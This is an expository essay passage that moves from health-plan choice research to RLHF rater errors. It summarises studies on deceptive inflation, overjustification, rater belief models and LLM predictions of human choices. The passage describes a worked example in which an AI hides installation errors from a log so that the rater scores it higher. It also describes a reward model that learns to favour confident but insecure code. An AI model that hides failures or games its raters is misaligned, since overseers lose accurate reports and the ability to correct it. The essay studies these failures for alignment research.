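Handel and Schwartzstein think the cause of a poor choice matters more for some policies than for others. If a policy steers people firmly, through defaults or regulation, policymakers only need to know which option is better for the people affected. If a policy removes one obstacle and then leaves people to choose, it has to remove the obstacle that caused the poor choice. A leaflet about deductibles is this kind of policy, and so is a robot that asks its user for a missing feature.

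In 2013 the firm with two plans went beyond gentle steering and moved everyone out of the comprehensive plan. This was harmless for an employee who had only been wrong about the doctors, since her doctors stayed the same, but it could harm someone who dreaded the paperwork. Handel and Kolstad estimate that the median employee gave up $119 to avoid each extra hour of hassle she expected. If she expected 20 hours, the move did her the equivalent of $2,380 in harm if she was right and none if she was wrong. So even firm steering depends on part of the diagnosis, namely whether the hassle people were avoiding is real. Handel and Kolstad accept this and calculate the harm both ways.

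They also show a case where the diagnosis changes the conclusion. Patients who pay more of their own bills use less care, and economists count some of the care they give up as waste. The move was worthwhile if the savings outweighed the added risk. With the higher estimate of risk aversion, that requires a price elasticity of at least 0.280, meaning that a 10% rise in price cuts use of care by 2.8%. With the survey answers included, 0.178 is enough. An experiment by the RAND Corporation put the elasticity at about 0.18, so the move was worthwhile, very narrowly, only on the second estimate. That result assumes that the care patients gave up was worthless. If they valued it at the share of the price they would have paid, the thresholds rise to 0.407 and 0.258, and the move was not worthwhile on either estimate.

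Explanation can do harm overall even when it is the right remedy for each person. In *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2015) used the same kind of data, on choices, claims and knowledge at a large firm, to model the effects of reducing frictions. In the model, better-informed healthy employees left the comprehensive plan, which made it more expensive for everyone who stayed. The market for that plan nearly collapsed in their setting, and people were worse off overall.

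Suppose four employees expect medical bills of $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $9,000, and each would pay an extra $1,500 for the security of full cover. While they are confused about the plans, all four buy full cover at a premium of $4,000, their average cost. After someone explains the plans, the first two realise that cover is worth only $2,500 and $3,500 to them, and they leave. The premium for the other two rises to $6,500. Cover is worth only $5,500 to the third, so she leaves too, and the fourth then pays $9,000. Each of them chose correctly, but three have lost security that was worth $1,500 to each.

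Handel and colleagues find that payments between plans, which compensate a plan for attracting sicker members, undo much of this damage. In the invented case, payments that held the premium at $4,000 would keep the third employee in the plan. Such payments have little effect on their own while people remain confused, because few of them respond to prices.

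## People who rate AI answers

An employee who misreads a health plan mostly harms herself, but when someone who rates AI answers misreads one, developers may train a system to give similar answers. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the rater is the demonstrator and the reward model is the learner.

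Developers usually assume that a rater is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she is more likely to choose an answer the higher its total reward according to her own values. If so, the probability that she prefers one answer to another determines the difference between their rewards. Unlimited comparisons would then determine the reward of every answer except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change which answer is best. But this also assumes that the rater knows what the system did.

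### Rating a log file

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the rater sees everything the AI system does. In one example, a system installs software by typing commands, and the rater sees only a log. The system can try to install a package normally, or it can do so in a way that keeps any error messages out of the log. If the log contains nothing about the package, the rater doesn't know whether the system never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

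The numbers here are invented. A working installation is worth 6 to her, an untouched computer 0 and a failed installation −5. Hiding errors lowers the value by another 1, because it makes later faults harder to find. Half of attempts succeed, and a success produces the same log whether or not errors are hidden, so she suspects nothing. When the log is empty, she thinks a hidden failure (−6) and no attempt (0) are equally likely, so she rates it −3.

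| What the system does | Average worth to her | Average worth according to her ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and lets errors show | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3 |

Hiding errors is the worst of the three but gets the best ratings. More comparisons would only increase the reward model's confidence in the last column. This is a concept mismatch because the learner treats the rater's picture of events (M) as the full record, when it is her guess from a log.

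Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the trained system looks better to the rater than the best possible system would, and she overestimates it by more. A more suspicious rater would stop it. In the example, hiding errors no longer earns a better rating once she puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion can cause a second failure, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a rater who takes silence as a sign of laziness trains the system to print a long log that she would rather not see. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a system that is best by her ratings but not by her values must show at least one of the two failures when compared with one that is best by her values but not by her ratings.

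They then gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs. In four tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner that allowed for the rater's beliefs found it three times. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, the rater's ratings did not determine the best policy. She could not tell a clean success from one in which the system was ready to hide errors, so the learner could infer only an average of the values she placed on the two. When ratings are enough to determine a rater's values, sufficiently small errors in the learner's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, although the constant in that guarantee can be large.

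### Rating in her own terms

Nobody forms probabilities over every sequence of commands a program might have typed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that a rater thinks in features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security hole. Their human belief model has four parts: her list of features, how strongly each is really present in each piece of behaviour, how strongly she believes it is present given what she sees, and the range of rewards she might attach to the features. Then

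worth = sum over features of (real strength × her reward for the feature)

rating = sum over features of (strength she believes in × her reward for the feature)

In one example, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. A learning algorithm that accounted for this mistaken belief would infer that the raters valued grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

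In the paper's code example, the rater cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose she rewards them at −5, −2, 1 and 3 (these values are not in the paper).

| Code block | What she believes it contains | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | syntax errors 1, validity 1 | 1 |
| 2 | simplicity 1, validity 1 | 4 |
| 3 | syntax errors 3, validity 2 | 0 |
| 4 | validity 1 (she misses a security hole) | 3 |
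| 5 | security hole 1, validity 1 | −2 |

From the first four blocks, a learner that assumes she notices everything infers three of the rewards correctly but also infers that she is indifferent to security holes. A learner that knows she missed the hole in block 4 has no evidence about how she values them. She does notice the hole in the fifth block, and the learner that knows what she noticed now infers its true value, −5. The learner that assumes she notices everything has two blocks with identical contents but ratings of 3 and −2. These imply values of 0 and −5 for the hole, so it infers the average, −2.5.

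Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when ratings, interpreted with it, determine the value of everything the AI might do. A model is complete if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater, at some point, believes she sees. The first four blocks don't meet this condition because none of them looks insecure to her. She must notice some security holes, though not all, and the learner must know which ones she notices. Knowledge about the rater's values can also help the learner infer what the ratings don't reveal. In another example, a child rates three stories, none of them scary. If the learner already knows that children's feelings about scariness and about moral lessons are equal and opposite, it can infer how the child feels about scariness from how the child feels about moral lessons.

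No developer has a rater's true list of features, so Lang and Forré ask when a different list will do. One belief model covers another if, for any rewards the other allows, it also allows rewards that give every behaviour the same worth and everything the rater sees the same rating. A model that covers the rater's true one may leave more doubt about her values, but if it is complete, it still yields them. Covering is guaranteed if one set of fixed weights turns the learner's features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. Rane and colleagues claim that machines must share our concepts before they can learn our values, but in Lang and Forré's theory the learner needs only concepts from which it can build the rater's.

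In their worked example, a hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid. The rater looks from below, so she can't see how far up either one is, but she can see when the hand presses. She values pressing the button and considers only whether the two are on the same square, side by side or diagonal. The learner distinguishes all sixteen arrangements. If it considers only rewards that stay the same when the grid is rotated or mirrored, it covers her model, and her ratings determine all the rewards. One view can arise only from pressing while the two are diagonal, so it fixes the reward for that case. Another view adds only the side-by-side case and a third adds only the same square, so those rewards are fixed in turn.

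If the learner allows any reward for pressing, the rater's ratings don't settle which reward is correct. Two arrangements with the hand beside the button are mirror images that look identical from below. A reward of 5 for pressing in one and −5 in the other would leave all her ratings unchanged, and a system trained on that reward could end up pressing an empty square. The learner can rule out such rewards if it knows that orientation doesn't matter to her.

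For real raters, Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's internal representations as the list of features, and a second version of the model to stand in for the rater's beliefs. The second version could be shown only what the rater saw, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or taken from an earlier, less capable stage of the same model. They would fit rewards to the ratings using the second version, then apply those rewards to the first. They have not tested the proposal, and they call imitating the rater's beliefs its most speculative part. It does not model how she chooses, which they leave to future work.

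### Knowing the gamble, misjudging the gambler

A language model can interpret a choice the same way a person does and still predict the wrong decision. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices. Each problem, answered by at least 15 people, offered two gambles with stated prizes and probabilities, such as a sure $5 or an even chance of $10. The models predicted what a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

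The table shows the results with step-by-step reasoning. The paper uses a correlation and a squared error to measure how far each set of choices departs from always taking the higher average payoff. These figures are consistent with yes-or-no data, for which the squared error equals the share of problems where the choices differ from that rule. The middle column is converted on that basis.

| | Problems in which the choice is the higher average payoff | Correlation with people's actual choices |
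|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 0.61 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were closer to what people do.

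Liu and colleagues treat the higher average payoff as the rational choice. But a person who prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $11 may simply dislike risk, and economists who study insurance would count that dislike among her values. So the models mispredicted people's choices, but it isn't settled whether the error was about how people decide or what they want.

A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models saw 47 choices among bundles of sweets, compared every pair, and judged which choice was better evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with that of a model of noisy rational choice. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation with people fell to 0.87. Liu and colleagues point out that people also judge each other to be more rational than they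 are, so a model can agree with human judges about someone's motives while both are wrong.

In a later study, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), 11 models simulated nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, as a test of whether they would reproduce the original findings. Larger and newer models did better. A small version of Qwen failed on six of the nine, while the largest reproduced seven. Nearly all the models failed at least one, most often a study of how waiting times affect purchases. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested the answers that models give for themselves. More advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, and the advanced large ones were often rational on tasks about beliefs. The result on preferences contrasts with the gambles, where stronger models expected people to take the higher average payoff far more often than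 people do. Neither study shows whether current models would still make that error, because the models named in the first are mostly from 2024 or earlier and the second did not ask models to predict other people.

The gambles give only indirect evidence about Lang and Forré's proposal, because it relies on a model's internal representations and the gambles tested only its answers. Lang and Forré would ask a model to think like a typical evaluator, much as Liu and colleagues did, and in the gambles the more capable models answered as if people calculated better than they do. A weaker model is not an obvious substitute. Llama 3 8B chose the higher average payoff about as often as people did, but it predicted their choices worst, so its mistakes were largely different from theirs.

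### One bad rating, three diagnoses

A rater compares two pieces of code for searching a customer database. One comes with a confident explanation but lets an attacker read every record. The other is safe and comes with advice to test it first. She prefers the insecure one. She may not have seen the flaw, because it is in a file she did not open. She may have read the line without recognising the danger. Or she may have understood the flaw and liked the confident tone more than she minded it.

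In this invented calculation, β is 1 and a flaw she recognises is worth −4 to her. A confident tone is worth 1 in the first two cases, and in the third it weighs 5 in her choice. All three raters then pick the insecure answer equally often, and we can tell them apart only by changing the comparison.

| Change to the comparison | Did not see it: picks the insecure answer | Did not understand it | Preferred the tone |
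|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Someone shows her the line | 5% | 73% | 73% |
| Someone also explains the danger | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Both explanations have the same tone | 50% | 50% | 2% |

If she did not see the flaw, more ratings of the same kind won't help, because they only teach the reward model more exactly how the answers look to her. Showing her the file fixes the rating but takes more of her time. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow, full checks with many quick, partial ones. Training raters to be more suspicious can also help, up to a point. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, report a human study in which raters' beliefs about an AI's abilities affected their preferences and simple interventions changed those beliefs. But the installation example shows that raters who are too suspicious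 reward padding. A better model of the rater helped in three of four simulated tests, which is weak evidence for using one with real raters.

If she did not understand the flaw, she needs an explanation, because opening the file won't help. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Teaching her about this kind of attack should also help her find such flaws in later ratings, or the developer could hire someone who already knows about it. More ratings help only if she recognises some flaws of this kind and the rater model includes information about which ones she missed, as the five code blocks showed. If she has never heard of such attacks, her ratings don't contain the information, and even the best rater model can only report uncertainty.

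The third rater already has all the information, so showing her the file or the explanation doesn't change her rating. A belief model doesn't help either, because her beliefs are correct. Lowering β would shrink the weights of flaw and tone together and leave their order unchanged. Comparisons between answers with the same tone would help, because they show how much she minds the flaw. The reward model already does better here than in the other two cases, where it learns that the flaw doesn't matter. Here it learns that she dislikes the flaw, but also that confidence is worth more than safety, so the trained system would sound confident whether or not it should.

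Deciding whether to remove the weight on tone requires a judgement about what the rater wants, as does deciding that the dieter really prefers the café. A developer who thinks tone sways her against her real preferences could instruct raters to ignore it, or could give less weight to comparisons in which the tones differ, using the varying β described at the start. The human study by Dandekar and colleagues concerns beliefs about ability, so it does not show that such an instruction would work. Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt that a language model could supply the missing account of how she chooses.

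The three diagnoses can also overlap. A rater who cannot check the code may reasonably take a confident tone as a sign that the author knew what they were doing. She appears to prefer the tone, but her preference rests on a belief about the code and will probably disappear once someone explains the code's flaw.
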